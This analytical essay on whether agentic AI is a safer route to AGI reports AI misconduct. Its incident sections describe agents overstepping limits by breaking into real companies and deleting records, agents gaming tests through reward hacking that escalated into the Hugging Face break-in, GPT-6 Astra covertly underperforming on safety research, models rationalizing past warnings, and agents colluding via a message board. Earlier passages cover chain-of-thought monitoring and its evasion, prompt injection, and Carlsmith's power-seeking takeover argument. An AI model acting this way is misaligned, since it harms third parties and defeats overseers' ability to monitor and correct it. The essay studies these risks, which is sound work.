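Current models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which should help Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument because people can now read the thinking behind a plan as well as the plan itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety institutes, recommends monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It describes the method as promising but imperfect, and warns that the opportunity may be fragile. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind call the chain of thought a window into a model's reasoning. They argue that people can use it to watch for scheming and deception, and want developers to preserve it.

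People can read some of a language agent's reasoning partly because of how most language models work. A model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than that, the model has to continue it in text, using earlier tokens as working notes. Models also seem to have little control over these notes so far. In an OpenAI study described in Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, none of the 13 models followed instructions to alter their reasoning more than about 15 percent of the time.

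But a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about the answers, and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may make the reasoning look less informative than it is. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it, and that many of the same explanations count as faithful by other measures.

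Reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behavior for violations. The monitor missed 19 percent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses, especially since the two models are closely related. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed in the actions alone, so this result doesn't show that monitors should ignore the reasoning.

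*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) provides a more direct test of the philosophers' second step. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. After staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but only about 10 percent when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

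Here the stated goal was to complete the task, but Astra's effort depended on something else. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. That makes the motive less alarming, but quiet underperformance is still a safety problem because, unlike a refusal, it hides the agent's conflicting aim. It looks like ordinary failure, particularly on tasks where the success rate is low anyway, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, although the company did not find the exact cause.

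The philosophers claim only that language agents reduce risk, so their argument doesn't require an agent's text to reveal everything. But their estimate does assume that readable text makes dangerous plans much easier to detect. If it doesn't, and Carlsmith's third probability stays at 40 percent, the smaller reductions elsewhere give an overall risk of 0.20 × 0.49 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.037. That is still a useful improvement on 10 percent, but less than a threefold reduction.

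Training can also make agents' reasoning less readable. *But some AIs partly think in English*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The page's more basic objection is that warning signs are useful only to people who can fix the problem.

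New designs are another threat. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, explains that such a model loops an intermediate result back through its network several times before it writes a token. A 100-layer model that loops four times does 400 layers' worth of calculation between one readable token and the next. The text it writes may be as clear as before, but the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

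Outsiders may also be unable to read the text that does exist. The scaffold that took Astra to 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and publish the results. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that companies should not trade this kind of scrutiny for greater capability. If language agents are safer because their text is readable, each such trade weakens the case for them, even if the system still takes its instructions in English.

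### Easier alignment and malicious users

Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, accepts that language agents would make alignment easier, and objects to them for that reason. If people can give a powerful system a goal in a plain sentence, they can also give it a harmful one. Armies in an arms race, governments that want to control their populations and criminal groups all have strong incentives to try. Yum adds that careless and misinformed users may not realize that their goals are dangerous. Even a mistaken belief that alignment is easy could encourage such people. Yum concludes that language agents make harmful AI systems more likely and would probably do more harm than good.

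To get from "more likely" to "more harm than good", Yum compares possible benefits of well-aligned AI, such as better cancer detection and economic growth, with possible harms, such as cyberattacks and surveillance, and argues that the harms are weightier. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that this is the wrong comparison, because cancer detection and surveillance will both improve as computer vision does, whether or not anyone makes alignment easier. Kirk-Giannini argues that the comparison should instead consider how much making alignment easier would change the probability of each outcome.

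Kirk-Giannini also points out that Yum's list of harms leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents might prevent. Yum suggests that misalignment is often harmless, and mentions a virtual assistant that gave an unhelpful answer about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a catastrophe are thinking of advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, not simple systems that make silly mistakes.

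If language agents cut the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent, as in the earlier figures, Yum would need to show that they raise the risk of an equally bad catastrophe from misuse by about 8 percentage points, which would cancel the benefit. If they cut it only to 6 percent, as in the 50 percent row of the table, about 4 points would be enough. Neither philosopher estimates how much misuse would increase. Kirk-Giannini therefore shows that Yum has not proved the pessimistic conclusion, but not that it is false, and he agrees that there may be hard trade-offs between the two risks.

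Progress on alignment may also help malicious users before it helps everyone else, because a criminal needs an agent to follow just one harmful instruction, while a developer needs it to keep to its intended goals through millions of different jobs and refuse harmful requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that agents often follow harmful instructions even when the same model refuses them in a chat.

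## Whether the danger comes from agency or from generality

A criminal can do great harm with an obedient AI system that has no aims of its own, and a system that does have its own aims could do as much even if everyone who uses it means well. More general ability makes both situations worse, but only a system with some agency can escape human control. To judge whether agentic AI is a safer route to AGI, we need to know which dangers come from agency and which come from generality.

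### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a standard version of the argument that people could permanently lose control of AI. It concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
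- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans toward objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power, for example if it got more computers or someone tried to turn it off.

Power would help such a system achieve almost any objective. An agent meant to raise a company's profits can't do so if it is shut down, and it can do more with extra money and computers. If its objective differs from what its developers intended, it has a reason to resist them. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

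Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied Carlsmith's probabilities to AGI, but Carlsmith deliberately avoids making AGI a condition. A system that excels only at hacking could meet his condition of advanced capability. That condition doesn't strictly require agency either, although some tasks on his list, such as military strategy, would be hard to automate fully without planning.

Agentic planning requires agency but very little breadth. The Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner because it chooses moves by working out where they lead. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to achieve anything.

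Strategic awareness is the condition closest to generality. AlphaGo's model covers only the board, so it can't represent a person reaching for the off switch. A strategically aware system needs broad knowledge of people, institutions and computers, but it doesn't need to be good at everything. Language models can learn much of this knowledge from ordinary text, and Carlsmith thinks that training on huge amounts of such text makes it harder to keep a system ignorant of its situation.

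In this argument, loss of control requires agency, broad understanding and at least one powerful skill. Full generality isn't necessary, but it makes a takeover more likely to succeed, because a system with many skills has more ways to succeed. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success.

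The step from planning to power-seeking is also disputed. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges mathematical results that others have used to support this step, including a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Carlsmith's argument is informal and doesn't depend on those theorems, but without them there is less reason to think that nearly every capable agent would seek power.

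### Four kinds of system

Agency and generality both come in degrees, but treating each as simply present or absent gives four kinds of system, each with its own typical risk:

| | Not agentic | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A program that predicts protein structures. Someone could use it to help design a toxin. | A program that trades shares by itself. It could lose a fortune before anyone notices. |
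| **General** | A chatbot without tools that answers expert questions in any field. It could give a malicious user knowledge they lack. | A system that runs a whole company by itself. It could gain power its owners never meant it to have and resist attempts to stop it. |

Today's coding agents fall somewhere between the two agentic examples. They are built on models with very broad knowledge, so they are much more general than a trading program.

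The general chatbot is a hard case because its user can easily make it part of an agent. A shop owner might ask it how to double sales, follow its advice, report the result and ask again. Together they form a system that pursues a goal. If the owner writes a script to carry out the recommendations, the process can continue without a person. The model's weights haven't changed, but the system is now both general and agentic. Writing the script might take an afternoon, while making a narrow trading program general would take enormous amounts of training, if it is possible at all. So it isn't safe to rely on a general model's lack of agency once outsiders can use the model freely.

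Agency can also come from combining programs that individually lack it. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's job with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the plans into tasks. The combined system pursues higher earnings even though none of its parts does.

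A narrow agent with wide access is difficult to classify for a different reason. The table leaves out access, which can matter more than either agency or generality. A trading program can't do much damage if a bank lets it risk only $1 million, but the same program could bankrupt the bank if given every account, without becoming more intelligent or general.

A narrow hacking agent could be even more dangerous. Carlsmith warns that a system skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very widely. Such a system would resemble a computer worm if it lacked strategic awareness, since worms can do enormous damage but don't plan around the people trying to remove them. Adding strategic awareness would make it meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, though it still wouldn't be AGI by any of the usual definitions. Developers therefore can't rule out loss of control just by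 stopping short of AGI.

### Keeping the understanding and removing the goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers pursue general intelligence without agency, which is nearly the opposite of the bridge claim. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author and a Turing Award winner, later founded the research organization LawZero to work on this idea.

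Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues divide dangerous agency into the ability to act on the world, intelligence, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think loss of control requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. A narrow AI has limited intelligence, whereas their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence but have no goals and act on the world only by giving probabilities.

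Bengio and colleagues attribute unwanted goals to imitation as well as rewards. A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not serve the user's goal.

Scientist AI would work roughly like this:

1. Software labels the training data by source. If an engineer's report says a bridge is safe, the system records that the engineer wrote this, not that the bridge is safe.
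2. The system considers theories that would explain the report. The bridge may be sound, or it may be weak and the engineer may have wanted to please its owner.
3. When someone asks whether the bridge can carry a heavy truck, the system averages the answers from all the plausible theories.
4. A separate layer of software compares the risk of releasing the answer with a fixed limit, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

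The averaging follows a standard formula from probability theory:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T)

Here D is the data, X is the question, Y is a possible answer and T is a theory. P(T | D), the theory's probability given the data, is higher for theories that fit the data well and halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose two theories about the bridge are equally probable, and the chance of collapse is 1 percent under one and 40 percent under the other. The average is 20.5 percent, so a city using the system with a limit of 5 percent would keep the truck off the bridge. A system that used only the more reassuring theory would put the risk at 1 percent and let the truck cross.

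Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues think that more computing power would bring the network closer to the correct answer and therefore make it safer, whereas more computing power tends to make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

The training also must not depend on the effects of the system's answers. A forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money, which makes the forecast come true. If training rewarded a system for such successes, it could learn to prefer forecasts that cause what they predict. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset. Users could also ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast.

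*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain assumptions this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a catastrophe, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Training wouldn't reward this, so it would have to happen by accident. If a catastrophe required 20 underestimates, each with an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of all 20 occurring would be 1 in 10^20.

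However, the mistakes may not be independent, since a single false belief about a chemical could distort all 20 answers. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and it doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper specifies what the labeling software must do but doesn't provide a finished method.

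### Would a predictor be useful enough?

Most companies would rather have an AI that does a job than one that estimates the probability of doing it well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor could do much of the work of science. It could propose several explanations for a disease, then identify the experiment that would best distinguish between them. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. A predictor could also check another company's agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm.

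Carlsmith considers usefulness the strongest reason to expect strategically aware agents. Running a company or winning an election seems to require the ability to plan. But he warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need. For example, someone might have expected a program to need high-level planning to write complex code, but it is unclear whether early language models that wrote code planned this way.

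In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, agree that very high intelligence is possible in theory without agency. Such a system could count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but not under OpenAI's, which requires autonomy. Genewein and colleagues add that even a system that only answers questions is a limited agent if it interacts with a persistent world, because its answers are actions.

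They expect economic pressure to push developers toward autonomy anyway. Human feedback is slow and expensive, so a company can save money by removing the people who check each step. They think the systems with the greatest effect on society will probably be fully autonomous agents. The same pressure would affect "myopic" AI, another design they discuss. A myopic system pursues only immediate rewards, so it has less reason to gather resources or protect itself.

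A non-agentic system might also need more computing power to reach the same ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one commenter pointed out that this could cancel some of the safety benefit. If a predictor had to be much larger than an agent to find a cure for cancer, its size might make it more likely to become an agent by accident. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

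Money and time are more immediate obstacles. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Bengio argued that the method could reuse most existing techniques and data. But LawZero had raised about $35 million, and training a model that could compete with the best would cost billions. Bengio admitted there was no guarantee it would be ready in time.

### How easily a predictor becomes an agent

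Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put Scientist AI in a loop like the shop owner's by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and having a scaffold carry out the answers. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers. This would help against ordinary customers, but anyone who controlled the whole system could remove the blocking copy. They say laws and treaties are also needed.

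On LessWrong, a critic argued that predicting and acting are harder to separate than the 2025 paper suggests. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender of the paper replied that how a system is trained matters more than how people use its output. Training on outcomes selects an agent's actions for their effects, while a well-built predictor gives the true answer regardless of how people use it.

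The defender's distinction matters for hidden goals, because if nothing in training favored particular outcomes, there is less reason to expect the model to deceive its users to bring them about. But a true answer can still be dangerous to act on. If someone asks what code would make a robot do its job and installs the code without reading it, the robot may be dangerous. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* similarly objects that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might correctly list steps that include building an AI agent to do it.

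Bengio told Wiblin that he now plans to develop an agentic version with the same kind of guarantees. For each possible action, it would estimate the probability of achieving the user's goal and staying safe, then use those estimates to decide what to do. But the proof published in July 2026 covers only the predictor, and the predictor's mistakes matter much more when an agent searches for the best action. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 dangerous actions and the predictor wrongly approves one in 1,000. About ten will pass, and the agent may choose one of those ten if dangerous shortcuts tend to work well.

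### Limiting autonomy instead

A less drastic option is to allow agents but limit their independence. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at Hugging Face, and three colleagues argue for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank systems by how much control the model has. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, calls tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that risks to people increase as users give up control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy.

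In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People found the error by comparing several warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep people in charge of irreversible decisions. It also shows that a system doesn't need general intelligence to be dangerous, since a missile-warning computer has almost none.

Their scale measures agency but not access or breadth. An agent that writes its own code inside a sealed test environment may be much safer than one that can only choose between two buttons, if one of those buttons launches a missile. Today's coding agents routinely write and run code, so the proposed limit, taken literally, would rule out many products already on the market, unless developers' restrictions on them count as enough human control.

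### Catastrophe without an agent

In Carlsmith's argument, one system has the capability, makes the plans and understands power. But people could supply the planning and the understanding. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could ask a non-agentic system to find flaws in their computer networks, write persuasive propaganda and design new weapons. Officials would decide what to attack and when. The system would need neither goals nor the ability to foresee its own shutdown.

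Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small-scale example of this division of work. The program could spread and sabotage machines, but people chose the target and planned the attack. A general AI system could help with many more parts of an operation, and its owners could copy it easily.

People who use AI this way would have weaknesses that a fully autonomous system might not. They would have to communicate, make decisions at human speed and keep their plans secret, so police or intelligence agencies might catch them. The AI system also wouldn't resist being turned off. But these weaknesses offer others little protection if the people using the AI control the police.

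Carlsmith's report doesn't deny any of this, because it covers only AI systems that seek power themselves. Bengio and colleagues also list bioweapons and political manipulation among the possible misuses of Scientist AI. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio went further and said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent loss of control. That judgment is informal and relies on his confidence in an approach that nobody has tested at full scale. But it means that a leading advocate of removing agency doesn't think removing it would make powerful AI safe.

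### The dilemma in the bridge claim

According to the full bridge claim, agentic AI leads to AGI while avoiding some of AGI's risks. If agents do lead to AGI, the result will be a general system that can act on its own, with both the agency needed for loss of control and the capability that makes misuse so dangerous. It will therefore have all of AGI's risks, except any that some feature of today's agents continues to prevent.

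If agents don't lead to AGI, they don't create the risks specific to it, but the same is true of any ordinary software. Loss of control could still be possible, as the hacking example shows.

Starting with agents may be safer during the transition to AGI, but if AGI itself is dangerous, this only postpones the danger. Developers who start with agents also introduce goals and independent action early, then add breadth. Bengio and colleagues would develop broad understanding first and add agency only after finding a way to make it safe. If agency is what makes loss of control possible, their order delays that risk longer, although it brings the risk of misuse sooner.

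The bridge claim avoids the dilemma if it means either that a specific safety feature of today's agents will remain in AGI or that people will use the time before AGI arrives to make it safer.

Anyone who claims that a feature of today's agents will keep them safe as they become more capable must show that the feature itself prevents harm, and that the agents aren't safe merely because they are too weak to do much damage. Readable plans are the best candidate so far. Researchers could test them by giving successive models the same opportunities to misbehave and measuring how often a monitor that reads their plans catches the misbehavior. The detection rate would have to stay high as the models improved, even when they had reasons to hide what they were doing. Developers would also have to keep plans readable even when a less readable design worked better or cost less.

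Supporters must show that, before AGI arrives, agents would help safety work more than the lost time would hurt it. Suppose AGI would take ten years without agents and six with them. Safety researchers would then have to work about 1.7 times as fast, on average, to finish the same amount before AGI arrived. Even if agents made that possible, companies would have to wait for the results.

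## Harm from agents that fall short of general intelligence

Extra time before AGI helps only if the agents in use during that time don't do too much harm. Part of the separate-path claim is that agents carry serious risks whether or not they ever lead to AGI. Agents are already widely used, so there is evidence about this part.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it has access to, how fast it works, how many copies are running and how good it is at its task. None of these requires general ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers used known weaknesses, and their tools made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no ability that ordinary criminals lacked.

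Suppose one company network in 1,000 has a known, unfixed flaw. A criminal who checks 20 networks a day will find one about every 50 days. If 100 copies of an agent each check 20 an hour, they will find 48 a day, even if no copy is more skilled than the criminal.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one long text, so it can follow a line in the material as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this prompt injection. For example, an invoice might contain a line telling a bookkeeping agent to email the client list to a stranger. Companies train models to ignore such lines, but nothing in the agent's loop guarantees that they will. An agent that follows such a line may send the email, whereas a chatbot without tools would only write a bad answer.

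In July 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer and the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers had also found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker and became dangerous only when combined with the hijacked agent.

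The security company Gray Swan measures how often such attacks succeed. In its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, testers get up to 15 attempts to make a model follow a hidden instruction. They succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models whose weights anyone can download generally did worse. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and no model resisted them all.

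Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who reaches many agents at once. If a hidden instruction on a popular web page works on one agent in 1,000, and 100,000 agents read the page, about 100 will follow it.

### A real company mistaken for a practice target

Agents can also do damage by misinterpreting a request. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic mistakenly told the model that it had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercise. The fictional company also happened to have the same name as a real one.

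In four runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and broke into its systems instead. It took login details and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records.

In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason and treated the company as part of the exercise. Anthropic later reran parts of the task with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of the harm. But Opus 4.7 didn't check before attacking a real company, as a human security tester normally would.

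### Cheating that led to a break-in

An agent may cheat even when it understands the request. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them, so the cheating didn't come from misunderstanding what users wanted.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 grew out of this kind of cheating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck, mostly on those tasks, gained internet access they weren't supposed to have and went looking for the answers.

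The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got login details for the company's messaging system. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data were not affected. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used four of other people's accounts on other services.

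Most of the agents already had the answers, but many continued for days because they had read that the test also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the rest of the break-in couldn't have raised their scores. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected access and login details that might help the group. This resembles the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument, although the aim was only to pass a test.

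Gray Swan's tracker measures cheating under less extreme conditions. It puts agents into 25 scenarios in which they can score well without really doing the task:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A customer can therefore avoid most of this cheating by choosing a different model. The figures don't show how often agents cheat in everyday work, since these scenarios give them a chance to cheat and many ordinary jobs don't. Gray Swan (2026) pays for its public tests itself and publishes the results, but it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

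In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

### People who use agents to attack

Some agents do harm by following instructions. In 2025 a criminal used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data and extort the victims. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the agent helped choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

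A more disruptive case followed in November 2026, when a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions led it to take several pension and benefit services offline as a precaution. Some stayed offline for more than 48 hours, and 600 extra staff had to help answer the phones, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Regular payments continued, and by the end of the month the department had found no evidence that customer data had been lost.

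Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. But the government has not named the tools or the attackers, and IBTimes UK notes that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone would be weak evidence, because ordinary automated software is also fast.

### Failures that pass from one agent to another

In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work separately improvised a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. They also adopted goals from each other. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to a real system, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

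An agent's mistake can also harm an organization that has nothing to do with its task. In another of Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. The intended victim was fictional, but 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. One belonged to a security company that the model had not previously identified, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to get into the company's database.

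AISI had a similar problem in its own tests that July. It had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found the messages and reused its accounts. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

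Reid and colleagues explain why such failures are hard to control. If one organization runs all the agents, it can stop any of them. If several organizations share a platform, they depend on agreed rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and some failures are beyond any one organization's control. The identities and deposits proposed for patchwork AGI would help only inside a managed market, and none of these incidents happened in one.

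### What better models would change

Few people would have called the agents in these incidents AGI. GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, had scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold. But the agents weren't narrow either. To publish its package, Mythos 5 had to write the software, open accounts and look for money to pay for a phone number. The incidents show that agents can cause serious harm without being AGI, but not that a narrow agent could have done the same things.

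Misread requests should become less common as models improve, because a more capable model can notice that an instruction is ambiguous and ask about it. Anthropic's first report offered some evidence for this. Of the three models, only the newest stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real. But when Anthropic later reran that model from earlier points in the same exercise, it usually continued the attack, so the good result may have been luck.

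Mythos 5 is a more worrying case. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay." It then argued that the internet must be simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but during the task it settled on the interpretation that let it continue. Greater capability won't necessarily fix that and could make the model's excuses more convincing.

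Skilled intrusion, by contrast, becomes more dangerous as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a hardened simulated company network without human help. Their safeguards were off, however, and, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, nobody was defending the network. More skill also makes the other failures worse, since Opus 4.7's misunderstanding would have done little damage if the model had been a poor hacker.

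Cheating could become rarer and still do more harm overall. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences may grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models can cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect. If better training cut the rate from 4 percent of runs to 1 percent, but the average case did ten times as much damage, the expected damage per run would be 2.5 times as high.

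Responsibility can be unclear no matter how capable the models are. One of OpenAI's teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the break-in. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the people who handled an outage caused by the agents didn't know what the message board meant, and the tests resumed after repairs.

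OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several organizations are involved. In the PyPI case, Anthropic and Irregular could both have checked the internet connection, and the security company could have isolated the system that ran unknown packages. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but this is voluntary. The law may not settle the matter because, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) points out, the major AI regulations were written before agents came into wide use.

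### Are these harms ordinary, limited and correctable?

One can reply that all this is ordinary computer security. Girard (2026), in *Agents*, argued that the fixes for five incidents from the summer of 2026 had already been published. In one incident, the Chinese model Kimi K3 found the answer to a security exercise in a public repository instead of attempting the task, and didn't break into anything. The Claude models also used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and proper isolation from the internet would have prevented their incidents.

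This argument about prevention is good but incomplete. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, so no specific fix could have been available. Ordinary software also doesn't invent people to win an argument with a maintainer. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

Anthropic's view has also changed. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After rerunning the exercises and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on the models' statements. The open internet connection was an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic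 edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

There is better evidence that the harm has been limited so far. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found only four incidents of this severity. Each involved copies working alone, and none of the models tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI's agents first got around their isolation during training, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the companies Anthropic's models attacked happened in tests that lacked the safeguards in customers' versions. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 with the normal ChatGPT scaffold and instructions.

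But we only know about the incidents that somebody detected. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. AISI says that in several of its cases, only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

Some known cases are less straightforward than the Claude ones. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped the task and used some form of deception. The list can't show how common such behavior is, because nobody knows how many jobs agents finished without trouble.

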